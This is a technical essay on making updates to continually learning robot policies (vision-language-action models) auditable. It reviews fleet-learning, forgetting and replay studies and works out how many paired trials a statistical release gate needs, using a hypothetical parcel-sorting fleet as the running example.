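# Auditable updates for robots that keep learning after deployment

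## How deployed robots are updated, and what an auditable process adds

Many newer robots run on a learned policy instead of a hand-written program. A policy is a function that turns what the robot senses, plus any instruction from a person, into actions. Teams often retrain the policy after deployment, which can change how the robot behaves on every task, including tasks the team didn't intend to change. An update is auditable if someone outside the team can later establish what changed, what evidence supported the change, and who approved its release.

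A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text on the internet. Developers fine-tune that model, continuing its training on a smaller, more specific dataset, until it outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own joint readings at time $t$. The output $A_t$ is a short sequence of future actions, which the robot carries out before the policy computes the next sequence. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe behaviour cloning as the usual training method. Experts demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstrated actions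 more probable.

Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion weights. No single weight corresponds to a rule like "hold tubes near the middle", so in practice nobody can tell what an update did by looking at the weights that changed, and someone has to run the new policy and watch what it does.

### Why teams retrain robots that already work

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training robots on experience from service because homes, shops and workplaces produce objects, layouts, requests and rare failures that no fixed dataset contains. Kadam and Parsa cite a deliberately hard simulated test in which the success rates of two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, fell from above 90% to 0% when the testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. This result helps explain why teams want data from real work.

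Retraining on such data helps, at least on the tasks the robots practise. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled episodes (single attempts at a task, from reset to outcome) from up to 96 robots to improve a shared policy. Success at a multi-stage phone-packaging job rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

In this method, an episode can also affect an update indirectly. An operator labels each episode a success or a failure. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches a shared store of successful episodes for stretches with a similar scene and arm posture. It then samples those stretches more often in training. When one robot drops a phone, the policy can therefore train more heavily on a success from another robot. The store holds only a rolling window of successes,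 so the team cannot later reconstruct which episodes shaped a given version unless someone logged the window's contents and sampling priorities at the time.

Li and colleagues warn that every update risks "safety drift", in which previously safe behaviour degrades unnoticed until something fails. They add that robots sharing one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) can make correlated errors. An update meant to repair a whole fleet can instead break it overnight.

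### Central retraining and learning on the robot

In central retraining, robots send their episodes to a server, which produces new weights for them to download. When updates come as discrete releases, one version, the incumbent, stays in service until a proposed replacement, the candidate, takes over. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) illustrates this with RECAP, a training method that alternates between collecting a batch of experience, updating offline and validating on the robot. An independent party can test the candidate during the pause between updates.

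Some teams choose not to pause between training and deployment. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots across eight tasks, using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from the outcomes of its own attempts. During a four-hour run, their server sent new weights to the fleet every 50 training steps. In the published algorithm, deployment comes straight after the training step, with no test or approval in between. The safeguard is an operator who may take over when an episode goes wrong. The server could save every set of weights it sends, but new versions arrive too quickly for anyone to examine them.

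Learning on the robot can remove even that. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that predicts the camera image its actions should produce, compares the prediction with the actual image, and uses the difference to update some of its own weights during the episode. It skips steps where its sampled actions disagree too much. In *Verify, Act, Distill*, Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) use a fixed model, which they call a verifier, to score candidate actions. More broadly, a verifier is any method that judges a policy or its actions, up to formal proof. The robot executes a weighted blend of the candidates, and successful episodes then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the main model.

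*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a live update can change a robot's next actions before anyone knows what the update does. Its constrained version of live updating gained an average of 3.2 percentage points over a comparable method on a simulated benchmark, though the benefit varied with the task and the robot. *TTT-VLA* (2026) adapts only a latent prompt, a learned input to the model, and does so from a stored buffer of experience, because fully online updates were unstable and the prompt tended to collapse. These are early results on particular models and do not rule out live learning, but they suggest that instability is a practical problem as well as an auditing concern.

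According to *Physical AI*, changing a model's parameters requires version control and regression testing (re-running old tests to see whether old skills survive), whereas adapting through context or memory does not necessarily modify the model. This distinction seems too narrow for audits, because a robot's behavior can change while its weights stay the same. *ICI-VLA* (2026) keeps every learned parameter fixed and steers the robot with short demonstrations retrieved from a library, so adding a demonstration may change what the robot does. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and Kothari (2026) describe robots that autonomously write everything they learn in the field into an on-board memory. Read strictly, the rule could exempt both designs from version control and regression testing, even though the second is designed to gain skills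 in service. A safer definition of a version includes everything stored that can alter the robot's actions, which means weights, adapters, prompts, memories and demonstration libraries.

On that definition, a fleet of self-updating robots can have as many versions as it has robots, each lasting until the next write. *Governable Individuals* (2026) proposes tracking the individual robot instead of the version, using a committed identity digest and an audit chain that covers even the removal of a learned rule. The paper discloses its authors' stake in the research runtime it describes and lists operator governance among the open problems. A simpler option is to let robots learn locally but treat the result as a proposed update, which is frozen, uploaded and tested like any other candidate. This gives up the immediate updates that made local learning attractive.

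### A parcel fleet under ad hoc fine-tuning

A hypothetical fleet of forty robot arms sorts parcels. Version 7 of their policy handles boxes and tubes but cannot handle soft bags, so staff sort those by hand. The team wants version 8 to handle bags too. Under ad hoc fine-tuning, the team uses its own judgement to retrain and ship the policy, with no criteria fixed beforehand, no linked record and no required approval.

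An engineer copies a few weeks of episodes off the arms, throws out those that look corrupt or unhelpful, and adds demonstrations of a colleague steering an arm to pick up bags. Nobody records which episodes the engineer kept. If tubes start slipping later, the team cannot tell whether the engineer threw out most of the tube episodes.

She fine-tunes version 8 from the weights on her workstation. They are probably version 7, though they may include a fix that went to one depot in the spring. Anyone who later needs to know which weights version 8 came from will have to rely on memory.

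The team then tests the candidate policy. It picks up 18 of 20 bags, somebody runs a few boxes through, and the result looks good. But the team doesn't record why the result should be trusted, including whether the bags were new to the policy and why 20 were enough. It also doesn't set a pass mark in advance, so nobody can tell whether 18 would have met it. Nobody tests tubes or records that they were left out.

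After a discussion in which everyone more or less agrees but no one person makes the decision, the team sends the new weights to all forty arms on Thursday. Two weeks later, a depot manager reports crushed tubes. The team then has to find out which arms were running version 8 when the tubes were crushed, and whether a working copy of version 7 still exists along with the software and camera settings it needs.

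Even careful teams can have these problems. *RoboLineage* (2026) calls the work of improving a real robot policy "surprisingly manual", while granting that expert groups already manage it with care. The paper presents its own record-keeping system, which is a reason to emphasize the difficulty, but the description is plausible. Only the people who did the work know the details, which becomes a problem when one of them leaves or a fault turns up months later.

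### The same update as a controlled cycle

*Physical AI* recommends a loop for continual learning: identify a capability gap, collect targeted experience, update offline, validate, and deploy only if the candidate meets requirements fixed in advance, keeping earlier versions available. The paper does not present the loop as an experimental result, and the loop does not include approval by a named person. The parcel update described next follows the loop with that stage added.

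1. The arms log every episode with the policy version, the instruction, the sensor data, the commanded actions, the outcome and any human takeover.
2. An engineer searches the log for the gap. Bags, it turns out, mostly fail after contact, when the material folds under the gripper. She writes the finding down, because it determines what to collect.
3. The team gathers bag episodes aimed at that failure. It stores a list of everything that enters training, including the box and tube episodes it mixes back in.
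4. A server trains the candidate while version 7 keeps working. Training on bags can make a policy worse at tubes, an effect known as forgetting, so the training objective has to cover old skills as well as new ones.
5. Before testing, the team fixes a release gate, a rule that accepts, rejects or defers the candidate. Boxes and tubes are protected tasks, on which version 8 may not fall below version 7 by more than a stated margin. (How many trials that comparison needs is a statistical problem of its own.) After the bench tests comes a shadow run, in which version 8 computes actions from live camera images while version 7 still moves the arms.
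6. A named manager signs off. A sign-off is a recorded decision to release a version on stated evidence. For riskier work she might ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
7. Version 8 goes to two arms first. This is a canary release, and the other thirty-eight arms follow only if the two behave.
8. The team monitors drops, jams and takeovers on those two arms against the rest. If the numbers go wrong, it performs a rollback, returning the arms to version 7.

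For step 4, *Physical AI* gives an objective with three parts. In simplified notation it is:

$$L = N + aR + bP$$

Training is meant to make $L$ small. $N$ measures error on the new task, $R$ penalises loss of old capabilities, and $P$ penalises undesirable changes to the parameters. The multipliers $a$ and $b$ set how much bag-handling performance the team will give up to protect boxes and tubes. An auditor would want to know who chose them and why. A low $L$ does not prove that the arms can still handle tubes, so step 5 tests this separately.

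Step 5 also carries a risk, because physical trials are slow and teams are tempted to test in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of a robot's actions. *Physical AI* allows synthetic practice near a known weakness but requires that acceptance rest partly on evidence the world model did not produce. If the simulator and the scorer share a wrong assumption about how bags fold, their results will match and the error will not show.

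The sign-off is still needed with the gate in place. A rule can check that version 8 passed on the test bags, but a person has to judge whether those bags resemble what the depot receives in December, and whether a new conveyor now brings people closer to the arms. The version record, which stores a version's data, parent, tests, approval and deployment, links that judgement to the weights.

Suppose tubes start slipping on the two canary arms because of a glossy wrapping that the tests left out. The controls have confined the bad update to two arms, though they did not prevent it. They have also kept version 7 ready and left a test list that shows glossy tubes were not tested. Good records alone would not have achieved this, and even a perfect record is of limited use to the depot if nobody can withdraw the policy. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for governing robot systems,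 treats auditability as one property alongside recovery, safe evolution and human override.

### What waiting costs

Controls delay updates. Wang and colleagues object that methods which collect data, train and then deploy cannot use new experience immediately, so they adapt slowly when conditions change. In the depot, people keep sorting bags by hand while version 8 waits for approval. Worse, if version 7 has a known fault, such as swinging tubes too close to the walkway, the fault stays in service while the fix is tested.

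Their experiment gives some idea of how much fresh experience helps. On four long tasks, the continuously updated policy averaged 0.91, where a score of 1 means every step succeeded unaided. The same method trained only on older data averaged 0.79. But the online run also had about 60 hours of new robot data, so the difference does not show how much a gate would have reduced performance. A team could let the learner run for its four hours and test the final weights once.

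At 120 trials per task, the number in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, that test would take 24 to 40 robot-hours for four tasks lasting three to five minutes each. Spread over the 12 robots that Wang and colleagues assigned to those tasks, that is roughly two to three and a half hours, not counting the time to reset tables. An operator could test one release this way in an afternoon, but could not test every broadcast.

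Batch updates can also improve performance substantially. Kadam and Parsa report that RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest task. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, their multi-task version of RECAP scored only 0.77 on the long tasks. More frequent updates may therefore bring gains that batches miss, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

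To judge whether the controls are worthwhile, someone has to measure how long robots run with known faults while the repairs wait for approval, and how often the wait stops an update that would have done more harm than the fault.

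## What learning in service does to robot policies

Waiting for approval is more useful if further training often damages a policy. Robots get better at the tasks they practise in service, but a policy that learns one task after another can lose its old skills almost completely. Mixing old data back into training prevents most of this loss. The experiments behind these findings mostly do not show whether the robots also become rougher or faster.

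### Sixteen robots and one shared policy

Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for all eight tasks. Four were shop jobs: stocking a flat shelf, correcting misplaced items, loading a freezer that has a door, and loading cartons into an open cooler. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box.

The policy first learned to imitate human demonstrations. It then trained with reinforcement learning on a stored dataset that also included failed attempts by older policies and recordings of people deliberately exploring failures. During the four-hour run on the fleet, it learned from both this dataset and the new episodes.

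The only reward was a 1 at the end of a successful episode, so the system had to work out which earlier actions had helped. A separate network, the critic, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the eventual success to expect from taking actions $a$ in situation $s$. Training then moves the policy towards

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the original imitation policy, which stays fixed, and $\lambda$ controls how much the critic's scores affect the new policy. An action the original policy almost never took remains unlikely unless the critic scores it very highly. During the fleet run, the learner also froze the vision-language part of the model and changed only the part that generates actions. Both choices probably limit damage to old skills, but neither prevents unsafe behavior, because the updated policy can still repeat any bad habits of the original.

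Fleet data are also messy, because the same situation may have led to a success, a failure or a human takeover. The system therefore learns a distribution of critic scores for each situation and takes its training target from a point in that distribution, choosing a more cautious point where the scores are uncertain. The full method scored 0.91 on the four long tasks, compared with 0.78 when a conventional single estimate replaced the distribution.

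Across all eight tasks, plain imitation averaged 0.76, while RECAP, the batch method, and HG-DAgger each averaged 0.85. In HG-DAgger, people take over when a robot errs, and the policy is trained to imitate the episodes that end well. The new method averaged 0.88 before the fleet run and 0.95 after it. Despite its higher average, HG-DAgger scored lower than plain imitation on tea brewing, at 0.60 compared with 0.64.

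None of the eight tasks scored lower after the fleet run than before it, and Wang and colleagues conclude that online learning preserved the policy's general abilities. But the robots kept practising those same tasks, and the training mix still included old data for them, so the comparison cannot show what happened to the base model's other abilities.

### Ninety-six robots and several versions at once

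*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes Collective Experience Learning, which trains a separate policy for each of five tasks: arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, plugging in a charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone box. After training on demonstrations, the policies succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. HG-DAgger raised that to 81.0%. The robots then learned from their own successes, with people only labelling outcomes and resetting the tables, and the average reached 97.3%. The charger task improved most in this last stage, from 60.0% to 97.5%.

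From the same starting policies, RECAP finished 11.5 percentage points lower than the new method on average. RLT, which trains a small correction to a frozen policy, finished 12.3 points lower, and people steering the robots by hand scored 16.7 points lower. The gap with RLT partly reflects the amount of data, since RLT had one robot and the new method had at least 16, though only the phone-box task used all 96 robots.

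Robots on the same task may run different policy versions at the same time. Cloud servers compute their actions and label each reply with the policy version that produced it. These labels are valuable to an investigator because a phone-box episode takes two to three minutes, so one that coincides with an update might contain actions from two versions. A log with only one version per episode would not show this.

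### Updates that damage the task they practise

In the 96-robot study, some training runs made policies worse at the task they were practising, whereas forgetting usually means getting worse at an earlier task. When only eight robots contributed data, success on stool assembly and phone packing fell below the starting level.

The researchers also varied the method's settings on phone packing, with 16 robots. The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time.

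| Setting changed | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| New weights every 1,500 training steps instead of 500 | 80.0% |
| New weights every 100 steps | 75.0% |
| Extra weight on matched examples fades more slowly | 82.5% |
| Extra weight fades faster | 70.8% |
| No search for successes that resemble recent failures | 64.2% |
| No neighbouring actions added around each match | 57.5% |

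Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the gap between 75.0% and 79.2% could easily be chance, but the fall to 57.5% almost certainly isn't. The policy behind that fall was trained on the robots' own successful episodes, and a team that shipped it untested would have doubled its failure rate.

More frequent updates don't always work better, which also complicates the argument against waiting. Sending new weights every 100 steps did worse than sending them every 500, perhaps because each version had too little time to gather experience. Wang and colleagues sent new weights every 50 steps and still saw gains, so the best interval evidently depends on the method.

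*Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the eight-robot losses occurred because a small fleet gathers too few successes to cover the failures it meets. Another possible cause is that the policy forgot part of its task, because the new training store excluded the demonstrations and human corrections used to build the starting policy. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Measuring forgetting in simulation

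Measuring forgetting across tasks requires teaching a policy tasks in sequence and repeatedly retesting it on the old ones. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. They taught four sequences of ten tasks to two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.5, and to three small policies with no pretraining.

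Their main remedy was replay, which means storing some data from old tasks and mixing it into training on the new one. In the standard setting they kept 1,000 time steps per old task, about 20% of that task's data. They measure forgetting by negative backward transfer, or NBT, which compares the success rate on a task just after the policy learns it with the average at all later stages. For task $k$ in a sequence of $K$ tasks, this is

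$$\mathrm{NBT}_k = s_k(k) - \frac{s_k(k+1) + s_k(k+2) + \dots + s_k(K)}{K-k}$$

where $s_k(j)$ is the success rate on task $k$ after training has reached task $j$. If a policy handles tubes 90% of the time just after learning them, and 70% and 50% after the next two tasks, its NBT for tubes is 0.9 minus the average of 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.3. Zero means no forgetting, and a negative value means that later training helped.

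With the standard amount of replay, π0 averaged −0.016 and GR00T 0.027, while the small policies ranged from 0.127 to 0.245. These results are the basis for the phrase "surprisingly resistant", and they are good evidence that a pretrained VLA needs less replay than a small policy.

The resistance depends on replay, however. When Liu and colleagues trained the same VLAs on each new task alone, NBT rose to between 0.56 and 0.76 on the two sequences they tested. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks, barely helped. Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that forgetting is often zero with replay of only 2% of the data, but in their results the VLAs' NBT in that setting was roughly 0.1 to 0.2, a loss of 10 to 20 points that would matter a great deal in a parcel depot.

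Low forgetting can also be misleading, because a policy that never learned a task well has little performance to lose on it. A version of π0 with no pretraining had an NBT of −0.039, as good as its pretrained counterpart's, but its average success rate was only 0.655, compared with 0.863 for the pretrained version. Anyone judging an update therefore needs the success rate on each old task as well as the change in it.

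Some apparently lost skills were easy to restore. After heavy forgetting, π0 regained its best performance on an old task within 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps, while a small policy needed 33% to 187%. This suggests that a VLA keeps much of its old knowledge even when the robot can't use it without retraining. The retraining used the old task's full dataset, though, so a team that had deleted its tube episodes could not count on the same recovery.

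### The same question on real arms

Two months later, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught π0.5, a successor to π0, on a pair of real robot arms. The policy learned five one-arm tasks in sequence, including stacking bowls and folding a towel, and a separate sequence of five two-arm tasks, including putting cola cans in a box and folding a T-shirt.

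By the end of the one-arm sequence, training on each new task alone had reduced the score for hanging a cup to zero and the score for stacking bowls to 20 out of 100. With replay, the final average was 97.2 on both sequences, and scores on the old tasks had risen slightly.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | π0, GR00T N1.5, three small policies | π0.5 |
| Setting | Simulation | Two real arms |
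| Sequences | Four of ten related tasks | Two of five tasks, and one of all ten |
| Standard replay store | About 20% of each old task's data | 20% of one task's episodes, shared among all old tasks |
| Scoring | Success or failure | Partial credit for completed steps |
| Measure of forgetting | Average drop over all later stages | Change at the final stage |
| Old tasks without replay | Drop of 56 to 76 points | Drop of 69 to 81 points |
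| Old tasks with standard replay | Gain of 1.6 points (π0), drop of 2.7 (GR00T) | Gain of 1.5 to 1.9 points |

Both studies reach the same main practical conclusion, that VLAs forget badly without replay and very little with enough of it, although their headlines are opposite in tone. Zhu and colleagues add that forgetting is worse on real robots than simulations had suggested, but their numbers support this only weakly. The drops without replay are similar in size, and the two measures differ in ways that could account for the gap. For example, if losses build up over time, averaging over every later stage gives a smaller figure than measuring only at the end.

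Their criticisms of the simulated tests are stronger. LIBERO tasks resemble one another, so learning a new one may disturb the old ones less than real work would. Pretraining for some VLAs may have included the benchmark's data, so good retention might reflect memory of that earlier training. The simulated studies also calculated the scaling of robot actions from the whole task sequence in advance, which gave the policy information about later tasks that a depot team would not have about next year's parcels.

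Neither study settles how far pretraining protects a policy on real hardware. Zhu and colleagues didn't run a small policy without pretraining to compare with π0.5.

### How much old data is enough

The same percentage represents different amounts of stored data in the two papers. At the smallest setting, 0.2%, Liu and colleagues kept ten isolated time steps from each old task, and every policy forgot almost everything. Zhu and colleagues stored complete episodes, and their nominal 0.2% included at least one from each old task. Performance on those tasks fell by only about 9 points. With ten episodes shared among all the old tasks, the loss disappeared.

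How often training draws on the store also matters. In the real-arm study, each training batch had a set probability of coming from old data. When that probability was 5%, performance on old tasks fell 21 points. At 20% it rose 1.5 points, and at 50% it rose almost 9, but at 50% the policy learned new tasks less well. The parcel team would face the same trade-off between tubes and bags, and an auditor would need to see that probability as well as the list of stored episodes.

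A setting that protects old skills through one series of updates may fail in the next. Zhu and colleagues had found that a probability of 20% worked on sequences that used either one arm or two throughout. When they ordered the ten tasks to alternate between one arm and two, the same setting led to severe losses on two-arm tasks after the policy trained on one-arm tasks. They suspect that one-arm training suppresses the commands for the idle arm. Raising the probability to 30%, and drawing two-arm episodes twice as often as one-arm episodes, reduced the average loss to 2.7 points.

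They found this out because they retested the old tasks. A team that treated replay as a guarantee would have missed it.

Replay also compared well with training on all tasks together. With the same number of training steps, joint training averaged 82.6 on the one-arm tasks and 83.2 on the two-arm tasks, against 97.2 for replay on both. Much of the one-arm gap comes from pressing a button, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100, and the experiments used a single random seed. The result is encouraging for teams that cannot afford to retrain from scratch, but it doesn't show that sequential training is better in general. (Teams can also leave the old weights alone and put each new skill in a separate adapter.)

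### The scaling file

Replay can also fail because of a small file that teams often treat as a preprocessing detail. A VLA usually outputs each action as a number between about −1 and 1, and the robot's software converts it to a physical movement. In a common scheme, the conversion uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a reference dataset:

$$a = q_{0.01} + \frac{\tilde a + 1}{2}\,(q_{0.99} - q_{0.01})$$

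Here $\tilde a$ is the policy's output and $a$ is the physical command. Suppose the percentiles for one joint are −0.1 and 0.1 radians per step. An output of 0.5 then turns the joint by 0.05 radians. If an update widens the percentiles to −0.2 and 0.2, the same output turns it by 0.10 radians. At a fixed control rate, the joint now moves twice as fast, although the policy's weights are unchanged.

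In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of choosing these percentiles on real robot arms. They used replay in every case and tested each saved policy ten times per task. The usual approaches caused severe failures. Recalculating the percentiles for each task changed what the policy's outputs meant, while percentiles from the first task could be too narrow for later movements. Their own method calculates fixed percentiles from eight varied movements recorded before any task training. It scored highest on all four sequences. Zhu and colleagues had earlier done well with percentiles from the first task, which probably works when that task needs a wide enough range of motion.

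A version therefore has to include the scaling file, since restoring old weights with a newer one would not restore the old behaviour.

### Safety drift

Widening the percentiles would probably break most tasks, and a team would notice. An update is harder to catch when it leaves task success intact but makes the robot squeeze harder, swing faster or pass closer to people. Li and colleagues warn about this safety drift. Version 8 of the parcel policy might place as many tubes as version 7 while gripping them with twice the force, and a test that counts only placed tubes would pass it.

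The training signals in the fleet studies allow this. Wang and colleagues reward only the end of a successful episode, and they acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model execution safety. A gentle success and a rough one therefore earn the same reward, and a quicker success is worth more if the learner discounts later rewards, as their formula allows. In Collective Experience Learning, the policy imitates the robots' successful episodes. If a robot shoves a charger into its socket and the operator marks the episode a success, the shove becomes an example to copy unless the task's failure criteria exclude it.

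None of the results above compares contact force, arm speed or distance from people before and after an update. The closest measure is completion time. Wang and colleagues report that their trained policy finished the long tasks an average of 23.75 seconds sooner than plain imitation did. They attribute this to fewer hesitations and retries, which is plausible and would be harmless, but completion time alone does not show whether the arms also moved faster near people.

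The real-arm study records some rough handling, deducting half a point if the robot knocks over a can and another half if it badly crushes the box. But it combines these deductions with task completion in a single score. Placing two cans earns up to four points, so a robot that badly crushes the box every time but does everything else correctly scores 87.5%, the same as one that never damages anything but leaves the last can out half the time. A depot manager who wants to know which of these robots is arriving can't tell from the score.

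These experiments make safety drift plausible, but they don't show how common or how large it is. A team could measure it with existing kinds of experiment by running the incumbent and candidate policies on the same trials, logging peak force and speed, and reporting them separately from success. Distance from people is harder to measure because the tests need a person or a realistic stand-in near the robot.

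### What a few hours of learning leave out

The 96-robot run produced 9,834 episodes in one working day. A hazard that arises once in 10,000 episodes would appear about once in such a run, and probably not at all in the 120 trials used to judge the result. Even if the hazard did appear, the method might retain little from it. A failure increases the training weight on similar successes, but that increase shrinks by 12% at each later search, so less than 8% of it remains after 20 more searches. As a result, common failures influence training more than rare ones. This is a sensible way to raise average success, but it prepares robots poorly for rare hazards such as a child reaching into the workspace.

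Over fifty updates, small losses that no single test would detect could add up. Wang and colleagues' fleet run lasted four hours, and the longest task sequence on real arms had ten tasks. The replay store in that study has a fixed size. With 500 demonstrations per task, it holds 100 episodes, which is 20 per task for five tasks but only two per task for fifty. Two per task were enough in a test with five tasks.

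The researchers also trained first and tested afterwards, so they never had to decide whether a new policy should replace one that already worked. Replay makes a bad policy less likely, and a release gate is meant to catch any that still occur (one simulated study compares the two directly). A gate would probably have rejected the eight-robot policies that ended up worse than their starting points. But the researchers found those losses only by testing every policy at length, and a team that updates every week would have to do the same for each protected task.

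## How many trials it takes to approve an update

A policy that drops one tube in ten will pick up twenty in a row about 12% of the time. Twenty successful pickups in a row are therefore weak evidence that version 8 of the parcel policy handles tubes as well as version 7 did. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) calculated how many trials a release gate needs to keep its error rate below a stated limit. An update like this one needs at least 702 trials under one statistical rule and 25,374 under another. In their simple simulation, a gate with too few trials stopped the robot from learning anything new.

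### What the gate requires

Before testing, the team fixes what Ma and Wu call a contract. It names the candidate, the tasks, the number of trials and two margins. On the new task, the candidate's success rate must exceed the incumbent's by at least $\eta$. On each protected task, it may fall below a stored earlier version by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$g_{\text{bags}} \ge \eta, \qquad g_{\text{boxes}} \ge -\varepsilon, \qquad g_{\text{tubes}} \ge -\varepsilon$$

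Each $g$ is a difference between true success rates. With both margins at 0.05, version 8 must place at least five more bags per hundred than version 7. For boxes and for tubes, it may place at most five fewer per hundred.

Nobody can observe a true success rate, so the gate uses the trials to calculate a lower and an upper limit for each $g$. It accepts the candidate if every lower limit meets its margin, and rejects it if any upper limit is below its margin. Otherwise it defers, and version 7 stays in service. It also defers if the team lacks the resources to run one of the required tests. A deferred candidate may be good, and the team can test it again, but only with new trials.

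A learned simulator may help the team choose which candidate to test, but its scores never count towards the limits.

### Why the error allowance shrinks

Requiring statistical evidence before changing a policy is an older idea. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a minimum performance and a probability $\delta$ of wrongly approving a policy below it. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to find one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The test needs separate data because a search through many policies will usually find one that does well on the search data by luck.

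One test reweights old episodes according to how likely the candidate update would have been to take the same actions, instead of running the candidate. On Mountain Car, a standard toy problem, the strictest version of the test improved the policy using 900 episodes, and an approximate version could do so with as few as 50. Each weight is a product of one probability ratio per action, so the weights would probably become too erratic to use over the many actions in a parcel pick, and robot teams mostly have to run the candidate.

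Thomas and colleagues also repeated the procedure to get a series of improvements, and claimed that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected limit reaches 100% at the twentieth round and no longer guarantees anything. A depot that updates weekly would reach that round in about five months.

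Ma and Wu solve this by giving attempt number $t$ a smaller allowance than the one before:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so all the allowances together come to $\delta$, however long the robots stay in service. The first attempt gets about 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. (Other schedules work too. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which concerns software agents that edit themselves, uses one that leaves more for the hundredth attempt.)

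Deferred and rejected candidates count as attempts, so an auditor has to know how many candidates the team tested as well as how many it released. A team that tests nine candidates without reporting them and presents the tenth as its first would use an allowance a hundred times too large.

### From 4,229 pairs to 117

The trials come in pairs. Someone places a tube on the belt for version 7 to pick up, then places an identical tube in the same position for version 8. The pair is a win (1) if only version 8 succeeds, a loss (−1) if only version 7 does, and a tie (0) otherwise. The average score estimates $g$. A shadow run can't supply such pairs, because version 8 never moves the arm.

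The simplest way to get limits is Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that every score lies between −1 and 1. With $n$ pairs for each of $m$ comparisons, the margin of error is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m/\alpha_t)}{n}}$$

Suppose this is the team's first attempt, with three comparisons (bags, boxes and tubes) and $\delta = \varepsilon = 0.05$. Even if the two versions tie on every tube, the results show only that $g$ lies within $r$ of zero, so the gate can't accept the update until $r$ is 0.05 or less. That takes 4,229 pairs. Each pair is two episodes, so the three comparisons take 25,374 episodes. At a minute each, one arm would need 423 hours to run them, or nearly eighteen days without a break.

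Ma and Wu get a much smaller number by counting wins and losses separately and putting standard binomial limits on each. If version 8 truly lost 5% of pairs, the chance of seeing no losses in $n$ pairs would be $0.95^n$. Once that chance is small enough, a clean run rules out a loss rate of 5% or more. The rule needs four limits per comparison (upper and lower, for wins and for losses), which makes twelve, and each gets a twelfth of the first attempt's allowance:

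$$\beta = \frac{0.0304}{12} \approx 0.00253, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.00253}{\ln 0.95} \approx 116.6$$

So 117 pairs are enough, and the whole test takes 702 episodes, or 11.7 hours on one arm. The robot and the standard of proof are the same as in the first calculation, but that calculation did not use the fact that the two versions always agreed.

The second rule is stricter than acceptance alone requires. A bad candidate gets through only if the comparison it should fail comes out wrong, so each comparison could use the full allowance instead of a third of it. That would reduce the number of trials from 117 to 96. Ma and Wu do need limits that hold for all comparisons together, because they reuse them to decide which old version to keep as a reference.

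The team can use the same trials to check for rough handling by logging peak grip force and comparing how often each version stays under a force limit, once for boxes and once for tubes. These two comparisons raise the requirement only from 117 pairs to 127, provided the force outcomes never differ either. They can catch an update that places as many tubes but squeezes them harder.

### When 117 pairs are too few

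The figure of 117 holds only if version 8 never fails on a tube that version 7 places. One such failure makes the gate defer, even if version 8 places other tubes that version 7 doesn't.

Real robots would seldom meet that condition. Suppose version 7 succeeds with 95% of tubes and fails at random on the rest. An exact copy of version 7, tested against the original, would lose 4.75% of pairs (0.95 × 0.05) and would get through 117 pairs without a loss only about 0.3% of the time. For a 50% chance of passing, it would need a little over 600 pairs for each protected task. A team that planned for only 117 would almost always defer the update, even though it changed nothing.

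How much pairing helps depends on why tubes fall. If they fall because some lie at awkward angles, both versions will tend to drop the same ones, and those pairs are ties. Pairing helps much less if tubes fall because the policy samples its actions at random, or because nobody can put a tube back in exactly the same place. Ma and Wu acknowledge that updates to a shared VLA may produce far more disagreement between versions than their simulation did.

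Proving the gain on the new task can also take more than 117 pairs, and it takes longer as the robots get better. Version 7 cannot handle soft bags, so about two dozen wins and no losses would be enough to prove the first gain. But suppose a later update raises bag success from 80% to 90%, with the new version alone succeeding in 15% of pairs and the old version alone in 5%. Certifying a gain of at least five points would then take about 1,100 pairs, or 37 hours for that comparison.

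The number of trials also rises as the list of skills grows. With ten comparisons on the eighth attempt, unchanged skills need 222 pairs each. The total is 4,440 episodes (74 hours), compared with 170,380 under Hoeffding's rule.

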